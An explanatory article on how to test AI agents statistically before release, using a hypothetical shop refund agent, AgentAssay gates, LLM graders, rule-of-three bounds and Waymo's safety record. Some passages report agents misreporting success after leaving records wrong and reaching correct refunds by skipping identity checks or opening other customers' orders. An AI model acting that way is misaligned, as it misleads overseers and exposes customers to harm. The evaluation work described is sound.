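The middle term measures how much the two versions' results vary by chance. The 1.96 sets the alarm line so that chance variation alone crosses it only 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds enough margin for a real five-point drop to cross it 80% of the time. If the shop only needs to know whether the new version is worse, it can replace 1.96 with 1.645, which lowers the number to about 340.

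The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference in rates, so small regressions take many more runs to detect. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% takes about 140 runs per version, but detecting a drop to 92.5% takes nearly 1,500. Even a test of that size is far too small to reliably detect a harmful action that occurs once in several thousand runs.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the price of one complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so a single check with 430 runs of each version would cost between $4,300 and $12,900. Simple runs are much cheaper. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. The shop could halve the bill by reusing the old version's results, but these are out of date if the model supplier has changed something since. Running both versions side by side avoids that problem.

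Checking many kinds of complaint separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, 64% of harmless releases (1 − 0.95²⁰) would trigger at least one false alarm and fail. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each check as the number of checks grows, which takes more runs.

### Stopping early

The calculation above fixes the number of runs in advance, so the team must finish them all even if the new version fails its first ten. With a sequential test, the team checks the results after every run and stops once the evidence is clear. Repeating an ordinary test after each run and stopping at the first alarm would push the false-alarm rate far above 5%, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

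The statistician Abraham Wald solved this in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the new agent's success rate is 95% or 90%, with the same error rates as before. The shop keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each success is slightly more likely from a 95% agent, so it lowers the score by ln(0.95/0.90), or 0.054. Each failure is twice as likely from a 90% agent, so it raises the score by ln 2, or 0.693. The agent passes if the score falls to −1.56 and fails if it reaches +2.77.

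An agent passes if its first 29 runs all succeed and is rejected if its first four all fail. On average, the test stops after about 80 runs if the true success rate is 95%, and after about 92 if it is 90%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 150. These numbers are much lower than 430 because this test compares one version with a fixed standard of 95%, while the earlier calculation relied on noisy estimates of two versions' success rates. A single test can run much longer than the average, so a team usually needs a limit on the number of runs and a rule for what to do when a test reaches it.

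### Three verdicts for a deployment gate

AgentAssay, published in March 2026, is a free software package that combines these methods into a deployment gate. Its main change to the ordinary test is a third verdict, INCONCLUSIVE. The developer writes a scenario, supplies a check that marks each run as acceptable or not, and sets a required success rate. The software runs the agent repeatedly, records every step, and calculates a confidence interval for the success rate. The verdict is PASS if the whole interval lies at or above the required rate, FAIL if the whole interval lies below it, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

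If a gate requires a success rate of 85% and an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs, the confidence interval for the agent's success rate still extends below 85% after 50 or 100 runs, so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, and the agent passes.

When the software compares a new version with an old one, it returns FAIL only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team has chosen. The minimum keeps trivial differences from stopping a release. The software returns PASS only if there is no significant drop and the test had enough runs to detect a drop of the chosen size. Without the second condition, a team could pass any version by testing it too little.

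The gate then combines the scenarios:

- If any scenario fails, the gate blocks the release.
- If every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour, the gate deploys it.
- If no scenario fails but some are inconclusive, or if coverage is too low, a person decides.

Bhardwaj measures coverage as five numbers between 0 and 1: the share of the agent's tools that the tests used, the share of possible action sequences, the range of situations the agent reached, the share of extreme input values, and the share of the intended language models. If the tests used three of the refund agent's ten tools, its tool coverage is 0.3. Nobody knows how many action sequences are possible, so the software applies a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If the tests produced 12 different sequences, four of them once and two of them twice, the estimated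 total is 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16, and coverage is 12/16, or 75%.

The overall figure is the geometric mean of the five numbers, so it is zero if any of them is zero. High coverage doesn't guarantee a thorough test. For example, the refund tool counts as covered after a single £5 refund, even if nobody has tried a £5,000 one.

For everyday pipelines, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 runs per scenario. With a required rate of 85% and the interval rule above, 30 runs produce a PASS only if all of them succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass about one time in five, and the gate would send nearly all its other releases to a person. Those referrals reflect the uncertainty left after 30 runs, but they bring back the manual approval step that continuous deployment had removed.

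In the main experiment on the software's cost savings, Bhardwaj compared a fixed 100 runs with sequential testing, using four models and three kinds of task. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs and cut the cost by 78%. However, Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults, and every run succeeded. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the method clears an agent that never fails, but not how often it would catch a worse version.

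The same caution applies to the software's "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise each run as a list of numbers such as its length, cost and mix of tools. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests, but the success rate never changed, so the pass/fail tests had no change to detect. A fingerprint could be useful if an agent starts making three times as many tool calls, but a difference in style is not necessarily a fault. Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving from reusing records of earlier runs, but acknowledges that a comparison with a new version needs new runs. Experiments with deliberate faults were still in preparation.

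### Two gates under test

There is little evidence from gates in actual use. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) covers four weeks and more than 20 internal releases of one company's in-house marketing assistant. The gate ran a bank of test questions, which grew from 59 to 133, and compared five measures with fixed thresholds. For example, at least 80% of tasks had to succeed, and at least 80% of answers that needed a source had to cite one. The gate promoted a version that met every threshold, held one that narrowly missed, and rolled back one that fell below 70% of any threshold.

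Of 38 evaluations, the gate promoted 36, held none, and rolled back the first two, in which only half of the relevant answers cited a source. Task success was 100% both times, so a gate that measured only task success and speed would have promoted them. This is a good reason to measure several things separately.

It is much weaker evidence that the gate catches regressions in general. Both failures came at the start and had the same cause. Every later version passed, and one of the five measures stayed at 100% throughout. Each evaluation ran each question only once, so the gate could not distinguish an unreliable answer from a bad one. The 80% threshold for task success was also lenient for an assistant that averaged 98%, since a version that failed six times as often would still have passed. Maiorano reports that no promoted version led to a later rollback, but the same gate determined whether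 a rollback was needed, and the assistant had not yet reached outside customers.

A companion study, *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), tested a gate with deliberately worsened prompts for a model that had to send support tickets to the right department. One prompt lacked important safety rules, and the other biased the choice of department. Maiorano tried both on two sets of 60 tickets, and the gate rejected all four combinations. This experiment was separate from the study's 162 main test configurations, which all compared models on answering questions from retrieved documents, a task in which the system takes no actions.

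Two of these rejections were easy because removing the safety rules cut policy compliance from 97% and 93% to zero. The biased prompt on the computer-support tickets lowered each measure by only one to three percentage points, or one or two tickets out of 60, which could easily happen by chance. When Maiorano ran an unaltered prompt on three random samples of 200 computer-support tickets, the share handled correctly ranged from 32% to 39%. The gate may have been right to reject the biased prompt, but a gate that rejects every change would also have scored four out of four, and the study does not report how often this one would reject a harmless change.

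### What counts as a correct refund

All of these calculations start from a list of successes and failures, so somebody has to decide which runs succeeded. Testers call whatever separates a right result from a wrong one a test oracle. The oracle for the rounding function is the number 8.49, but one for the refund agent is harder to find. If a customer writes that a kettle "stopped working after a few weeks", the agent might reasonably refund it, offer a replacement or ask for a photograph. Bhardwaj considers the problem acute for agents because they often have a range of acceptable behaviour and no single correct answer.

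A tester who doesn't know the right response to the kettle complaint can still compare two runs. For example, the response shouldn't depend on the order in which the agent reads the shop's help pages. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Because agents vary between runs anyway, one mismatch proves little, and the team has to check whether mismatches have become more common since the last version. Following this rule doesn't show that the agent's responses are right, since an agent that refused every refund would also follow it.

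Another way is to write tasks that have only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues did this for τ-bench by giving each simulated customer detailed instructions, such as to return a water bottle and exchange a chair for the cheapest version. The agent can conduct the conversation in any way. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent told the customer any required figures. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

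Even this careful process left mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Removing the faulty tasks raised measured success considerably. A shop with a similar share of bad tests could reject good versions for months, or change its prompt until the agent gave the wrong answers that the tests expected.

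Checking the database is still much safer than relying on the agent's report. Li and colleagues found that in about 10% of failed runs, on average across models, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. Their checks therefore look for unwanted changes as well as the intended one. A run fails if the agent refunds the right order but also alters another customer's order.

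### The right refund by the wrong route

An agent can reach the correct final state through unacceptable steps. Suppose a customer is owed £30 for a broken kettle. On one run, the agent confirms the customer's identity, looks up the order, reads the returns policy and pays £30. On another, it never confirms the customer's identity, opens the orders of four other people with the same surname, and then pays the right customer £30. The database is identical after both runs, because reading an order doesn't change it. But on the second run the agent has exposed private records, and next time it might pay a stranger.

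Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in τ-bench. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before processing a return, but an agent that skips this step and processes the correct return still counts as successful.

| What the agent did wrong | Does a check on the refunded order catch it? | Does a comparison of the whole database catch it? | Can a check on the path catch it? |
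|---|---|---|---|
| Paid £300 instead of £30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Also refunded another customer's order | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read other customers' orders | No | No | Yes |
| Skipped the identity check | No | No | Yes |

Checking the path by comparing each run with a single correct sequence of actions would reject many good runs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in different sequences, and it usually doesn't matter whether the agent reads the policy before or after the customer's order. A better check names only the steps that matter. ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents, does this by grading intermediate milestones and forbidden events along with the final result, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). For the refund agent, one milestone would be an identity check before the first payment, and one forbidden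 event would be opening an unrelated customer's order.

Such rules catch only the problems their writers thought of. The shop could catch more by having someone read a sample of complete runs, including successful ones, and add a rule whenever a run reaches the right refund in an unacceptable way.

### When the grader is a language model

Some requirements are hard to express as rules. A program can check that the agent paid £30, but it can't easily check whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or pressed a customer to accept store credit. Teams often give these judgments to a second language model, which reads the run and grades it against written criteria. Rabanser and colleagues used one to look for policy violations in complete τ-bench runs, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. They list using a model as the grader as one of the study's limitations.

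The marketing-assistant study tested such a grader on a small scale. Maiorano gave two people and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 answers, of which the automatic gate had accepted 40 and rejected 20. None of the three saw the gate's verdicts. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Graders compared | Share of answers on which they agreed | Kappa |
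|---|---|---|
| Model and automatic gate | 63% | 0.13 |
| First person and automatic gate | 67% | 0.17 |
| Second person and automatic gate | 63% | 0.00 |
| Model and first person | 80% | 0.44 |
| Model and second person | 73% | 0.15 |
| The two people | 83% | 0.36 |

Some of the disagreement with the gate is harmless. The gate rejected 20 answers, 16 of them for being too slow, which nobody could tell from the text. More worryingly, the model rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate accepted, for faults such as inventing product features or breaking off partway. The model may have been wrong about some of these, and the two people did not agree with each other well enough to provide a firm standard. Sixty answers from one application also can't establish how accurate model graders are in general.

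A grader may make more mistakes with one kind of verdict than with another. Li and colleagues used two language models to check whether their simulated customers had stuck to the facts of each task. When people reviewed 120 of the verdicts, they confirmed most of those that found no problem but far fewer of those that found one. A gate that used such a grader would raise many false alarms.

Grading errors also make regressions harder to detect. Suppose the shop's grader wrongly fails 5% of good runs and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would score about 90.8%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 86.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.25 and the results vary more by chance, so the regression check now needs about 870 runs per version instead of about 430.

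Bhardwaj recommends fixed rules wherever they work, and averaging several gradings where a model grader is necessary. Averaging helps if the grader is erratic, but neither averaging nor more test runs will correct a mistake it makes every time, such as accepting any refusal that sounds polite. To find such errors, the shop needs people to grade a sample of the same runs, and it has to decide what they should count as correct. In Maiorano's study, the two human graders disagreed on 10 of 60 answers.

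## How much testing would show that a harmful action is rare?

A few hundred runs can reveal ordinary mistakes, which an agent might make once in every ten or twenty conversations. The shop also has to consider mistakes that would be serious even if they happened once, such as refunding £30,000 instead of £30 or sending one customer's address to another. If the agent handles a million complaints a year and makes one of these mistakes once in 100,000 conversations, the shop can expect ten a year. It would like to know before the release that the rate is lower.

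### The rule of three

Suppose the shop runs n test conversations and sees no harmful action. If the agent's true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small rates, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

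By the statistical rule of three, 30 clean runs support a harm rate below about 10%, and 3,000 support a rate below 1 in 1,000. To show that the agent does harm less than once in 100,000 conversations, the shop needs about 300,000 clean runs.

An agent that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a harmful action. At 1 in a million, the chance is still only 74%. If one harmful action occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the shop needs about 474,000 runs in total.

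A test of 300,000 runs costs $9,000 at the three cents Bhardwaj paid for a simple run, or $1.5 million to $4.5 million at $5 to $15 for a complex run.

### Where agents break the rule

The rule holds if the runs are independent, they come from the same mix of situations as real use, somebody notices every harmful action, and the agent stays the same throughout. All of these conditions are hard to meet when testing agents.

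Li and colleagues' 10,140 runs of Claude Opus 5 included repeated tasks, so they gave only about as much information about its average success rate as 600 independent runs. If the same proportion held for the shop's 300,000 runs, they would be equivalent to about 18,000 independent runs, and seeing no harmful actions would support only a rate below 1 in 6,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a method that does not assume independence. It lets an assessor state how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

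The mix of test situations is harder to get right. If the agent does harm only when a customer pastes in a forwarded e-mail, and no test complaint contains one, then 300,000 test runs without harm provide no evidence about that danger. Customers also change what they write once they learn what gets a refund.

If the grader catches only half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles to 6/n, so the shop needs 600,000 clean runs. A grader that wrongly fails 5% of good runs would flag 15,000 out of 300,000, and people would have to read all of them to show that none was harmful.

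### Two arguments from 1993

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so the average wait for a first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing 10,000 copies for long enough to keep the risk of a wrong verdict low would take 342 years.

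Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is strict because aircraft fly so many hours. Even if a system fails only once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by extrapolation. They would fix bugs as they found them, track how the failure rate fell, and predict its eventual level. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program, whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

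The most frequent faults show up first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one military control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold for the average time between failures to grow less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

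Their main argument concerns what an observer may believe after a clean test. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that a system will run for another t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion such hours of prior observation. Any stronger claim must rest mostly on beliefs held before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development methods or past successes could justify such strong beliefs.

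Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for software that rarely receives inputs. If an input arrives only once a month in service, and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time for the aircraft standard falls to 16 days. They considered this of little use because such systems usually take longer to run, and somebody must still check each answer. But a refund agent partly fits the exception, since the shop can test thousands of copies at once. Finding realistic complaints and grading the runs correctly may then be harder than finding the computing time.

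### 275 million miles

A self-driving car on a public road cannot run faster than real time. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves as safe as people. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For confidence C and a failure rate F per mile, the number of miles without a failure is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

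With C = 0.95 and F = 0.0000000109, this gives 275 million miles, the same figure as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require driving until about 96 people had died. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

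Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release could not, by itself, show that self-driving cars rarely kill people. They were more hopeful about injuries and crashes, which are common enough for a few million miles of driving to be informative.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly". Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini, in the same exchange, defended the original calculation as a best case, because it assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Jones's arithmetic is correct, and fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. But a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already decided to release them, and the test was supposed to inform that decision.

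### What happens to the count after an update

The shop has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Suppose its agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and the developers release a new version every week. Each version completes 7,000 live conversations, so a week with no harmful actions supports a claim that the rate of harm is below 1 in 2,300. If every release counts as a new system, the shop can never support a claim close to 1 in 100,000, however long it operates.

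*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this strict view to self-driving cars. It requires test evidence to come from the software version that the claim is about, and concludes that each version needs some road testing of its own because an update can do unlimited damage. Littlewood and Strigini observed that most models of bug-fixing assume that fixes work, although a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. In some large systems that programmers have been correcting for years, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

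Throwing away all earlier evidence seems wasteful, though, especially if the update only corrects one line in a help page. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) applied models of bug-fixing to 51 months of human take-overs in test cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The cars received software updates throughout. They found the models promising for planning tests. However, a trend in take-overs can't support a claim about deaths, and the newest version may not follow the trend.

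### Carrying evidence over

Zhao and colleagues also used a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can defend. The conservative version requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend, and its result is the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would give.

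Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, applied this to updates. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no less safe than the old one, however safe the old one really was. Let p be the highest acceptable rate of harm, and ε a stricter rate that each version has some prior chance of meeting. If the old version has a practically unlimited clean record and the new one has completed n clean runs, the confidence that the new version meets the limit is at least

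φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the refund agent, let p be 1 in 100,000 and ε 1 in a million. The shop then needs these numbers of new clean runs:

| Confidence that the update did no harm (φ) | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 173,000 | 357,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 266,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 183,000 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 |

Without an old record, an assessor who gave the new agent an even chance of meeting the stricter rate would need about 327,000 clean runs to become 95% confident that it does. The old record can therefore save a lot of testing. But when n is zero, the formula reduces to φ, so the shop's confidence in the new version cannot exceed its confidence that the update did no harm, however long the old clean record is.

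The shop might estimate φ from its own releases. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this: if somebody starts with no opinion about a method and then sees it succeed n times out of n, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is about 95% after 20 harmless releases and 99% after 98. The estimate assumes that the shop would have noticed any harm and that the releases are alike, so 98 small changes to a prompt are poor evidence about switching to a new language model.

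If an update only adds an independent safety check, it is reasonable to believe that the new system is no worse than the old one, however safe the old one really was, since the new version should fail only where the old one did. Under the weaker belief that systems like the new one are usually no worse than systems like the old one, a longer failure-free record for the old system can lower confidence in the new one. In one example from earlier work, confidence in the new system rose until the old one had handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then began to fall. The weaker belief allows that the new system may be worse mainly if the old one was extremely safe, and a very long failure-free record makes it more likely that the old one was.

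A simpler shortcut is to treat the new version as if it were the old one and keep adding to the same count of clean tests. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse. The replacement may only have reduced a very high failure rate to a moderate one. Tests would have exposed the very high rate quickly, but a moderate rate can go undetected through many tests. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the cautious estimate of the failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is about three times the shortcut's estimate.

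A system's surroundings can change as well as its software. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. If there is 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. They kept the car's software fixed and left updates for later work.

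### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Of these, 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

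For the first 220 million of those miles, through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Its September update raised the figure for serious or fatal injuries to 95%, according to *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company now counts 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If the reduction was still about 82%, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, or roughly 0.7 per million miles compared with 3.8.

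These are Waymo's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it is weaker evidence about how safe the next software version will be. The company's dashboard divides the miles by city, not by software version, so it pools results from all the versions the cars were running. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that any software update or new area of operation can make past crash statistics a poor guide to the future.

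The fleet's size helps more with measuring injury crashes than deaths. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles, or nearly 4 million a week. If the whole fleet ran one version, it would have two or three injury crashes a week at the recent rate, while human drivers would have 14 or 15 over the same distance. One week would usually be enough to show that the version had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Reliably detecting that a new version had twice as many injury crashes as the last would take about nine weeks on each. To show that a version kills people less often than the American average, the fleet would have to run it for more than 16 months without a death.

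### The school buses

In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The recall covered just over 3,000 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo had already updated the cars' software in November.

Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. It told Waymo that five happened in November, after the company had said software updates would fix the problem. More illegal passes followed after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

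Crash comparisons leave out cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, so Waymo could have an excellent crash rate and still break this rule repeatedly. Miles are also the wrong unit for testing the fix, because driving on a motorway at midnight doesn't test how a car responds to stopped school buses. The district's count of 19 does not show how many buses the cars handled correctly. To show that a new version illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters on that version without an illegal pass. Tests with parked buses and actors could supply some of these encounters, but the updates in Austin suggest that staged cases can miss what makes real ones difficult.

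### Cheaper evidence

Kalra and Paddock urged developers to find other ways to demonstrate safety, but warned that some uncertainty would remain. The usual proposals are simulation, targeted tests of hard cases, and data on near misses.

Simulation can supply the refund agent's 300,000 runs safely, at low cost and within days. But the resulting bound applies to simulated customers, and what it shows about real ones depends on how closely the simulation matches them. If 1 in 10,000 real conversations involves something the simulation leaves out, clean simulated runs alone can't bring the bound for real use below 1 in 10,000, however many there are.

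Targeted tests can reduce the number of runs much further. Suppose the agent can do serious harm only when a customer disputes an order worth over £1,000, and that 1 conversation in 1,000 involves such a dispute. Three hundred clean runs on these disputes support a rate of harm below 1% among them, or 1 in 100,000 over all conversations, which would otherwise take 300,000 runs. This reasoning holds only if harm cannot happen in other conversations. A spending limit outside the language model can support that assumption for large refunds, but no control that simple rules out a leaked address. Littlewood and Strigini noted that software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers cannot find its weak points just by increasing the load, as they can with a bridge.

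Near misses are useful because they are more frequent than the harm. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock used, American drivers had about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a team could estimate the injury rate from far fewer miles and divide by 70 to get the death rate. That works only if the ratio is the same for the machine, and Waymo's figures suggest that such ratios can differ. Through March 2026, its cars had 18% as many injury crashes as human drivers but only 6% as many serious ones. Using the human ratio to predict serious crashes from injury crashes would have given about three times too many. Here the method overestimated the harm, but it could underestimate the harm from another system or the next version of this one. The shop can still learn a lot from near misses, such as refund attempts that the payment system blocked, because a sudden rise in them after an update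 is a reason to stop the release.

A team can add a separate safeguard so that the software itself doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from a separate system. If the refund agent attempts a ruinous payment once in 1,000 conversations and a separate check misses one in 100 of those attempts, a ruinous payment gets through once in 100,000 conversations, and the team can feasibly test both parts.

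The multiplication is valid only if the check is no more likely to fail when the agent does. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Similarly, the same customer message could fool both the agent and a second language model that reviews its refunds, but a fixed limit of £100 per refund applies whatever the message says.

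## Why can recorded traffic mislead about a system that chooses its actions?

The shop doesn't have to invent all its test complaints, because it has records of thousands of real ones. These include odd things that real customers write and simulated customers might leave out. But the customers in these records were replying to what the old agent said.

### Replay tests and shadow mode

A replay test feeds recorded inputs to a new version of a system and checks its responses. For the price-lookup service, the team might run a million of yesterday's requests through the old and new versions. If the developer changed only how the service rounds discounts, only the prices of some discounted products should differ, each by a penny. Any other difference is probably a bug that the team has caught before it reached customers.

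Recordings go out of date as the shop adds products and changes its settings. Shadow mode avoids this by sending each live request to both the old and new versions but carrying out only the old version's decision. The team compares the two decisions afterwards and also learns whether the new version can keep up with real traffic.

Both methods suit the price service because its outputs do not affect its inputs, so the new version would have received the same requests yesterday. The team can also test each request separately, in any order.

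### Where the recording stops being valid

An agent works in a loop. At each step it sees a state, which for the refund agent includes the conversation so far and the order record. It chooses an action, such as asking a question or paying a refund, and the action helps to determine the next state. In symbols,

aₜ = π(sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action. The policy π is the agent's way of choosing actions, f describes how the world responds, and wₜ stands for everything outside the agent's control, such as the customer's patience. A log contains the states that followed the old agent's actions. If the new version chooses a different action, the log does not show what would have happened next.

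Suppose a customer wrote that a £30 kettle had arrived broken. The old agent asked for a photograph, the customer sent one showing a cracked lid, and the agent refunded the £30. When the shop replays the complaint, the new version offers a replacement kettle. The next recorded message is still the photograph, which the new version never requested. The real customer might have accepted the replacement, insisted on the money or asked about delivery, so the recording can test only the new version's first response. If the tester feeds in the photograph anyway, the new version may well refund the £30, and the test will count a success in a conversation that could not have taken place.

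The new version might instead pay £30 immediately, without asking for a photograph. The customer in the recording turned out to be honest, so this looks like the same result with less trouble. But the recording can't show how many other people would claim for unbroken kettles once they heard the shop no longer asks for proof.

Shadow mode has the same weakness even though its inputs are live, because the customer is still replying to the old agent. The team learns what the new version would do at each step in a situation the old agent created, but not how it would handle the results of its own earlier choices. Similarly, a driving program running in shadow mode while a human drives is tested only from the positions on the road that the human reaches.

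### How small errors add up

Recordings can mislead badly even if the new version almost always makes the recorded choice. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied systems that learn by copying an expert. Let e be the share of steps on which the system departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert reaches, and let T be the number of steps in a task. If the system's choices did not affect later situations, it would make about eT mistakes per task. In a loop, the extra cost can be on the order of eT², counting the worst that can happen at one step as 1. For e = 0.001 and T = 100,

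eT = 0.1, but eT² = 10.

T is squared because one mistake can take the system into situations that the expert never reached, where e no longer describes its error rate. In the worst case, the system gets every later step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about e at each, and can lead to errors on up to T steps, which gives T × e × T, or eT².

Ten is an upper limit, and the actual number may be much lower. But Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction, and the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the sequence's length. With the same e and T, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes, 47 times as many as a test with correct inputs would suggest.

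A system that can recover from mistakes does better. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most u × e × T, where e is the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. For the refund agent, an unnecessary request for a photograph adds little because it only delays the refund, but a payment to a stranger can add a lot because even the best agent may not get the money back. To measure the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches, the shop needs a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions determine what it sees next.

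Ross and colleagues used the same reasoning to develop a training method called DAgger. The system acts for itself, an expert labels the right action for each situation the system reaches, and the developers add those examples to the training data.

### Driving models on recorded roads

Self-driving car researchers have compared replay with closed-loop tests more thoroughly than anyone else. In a replay test, the model receives sensor recordings from a car driven by a human, and the researchers score the steering or path it proposes. In a closed-loop test, the model steers a simulated car, and the next view it receives depends on where the car has gone.

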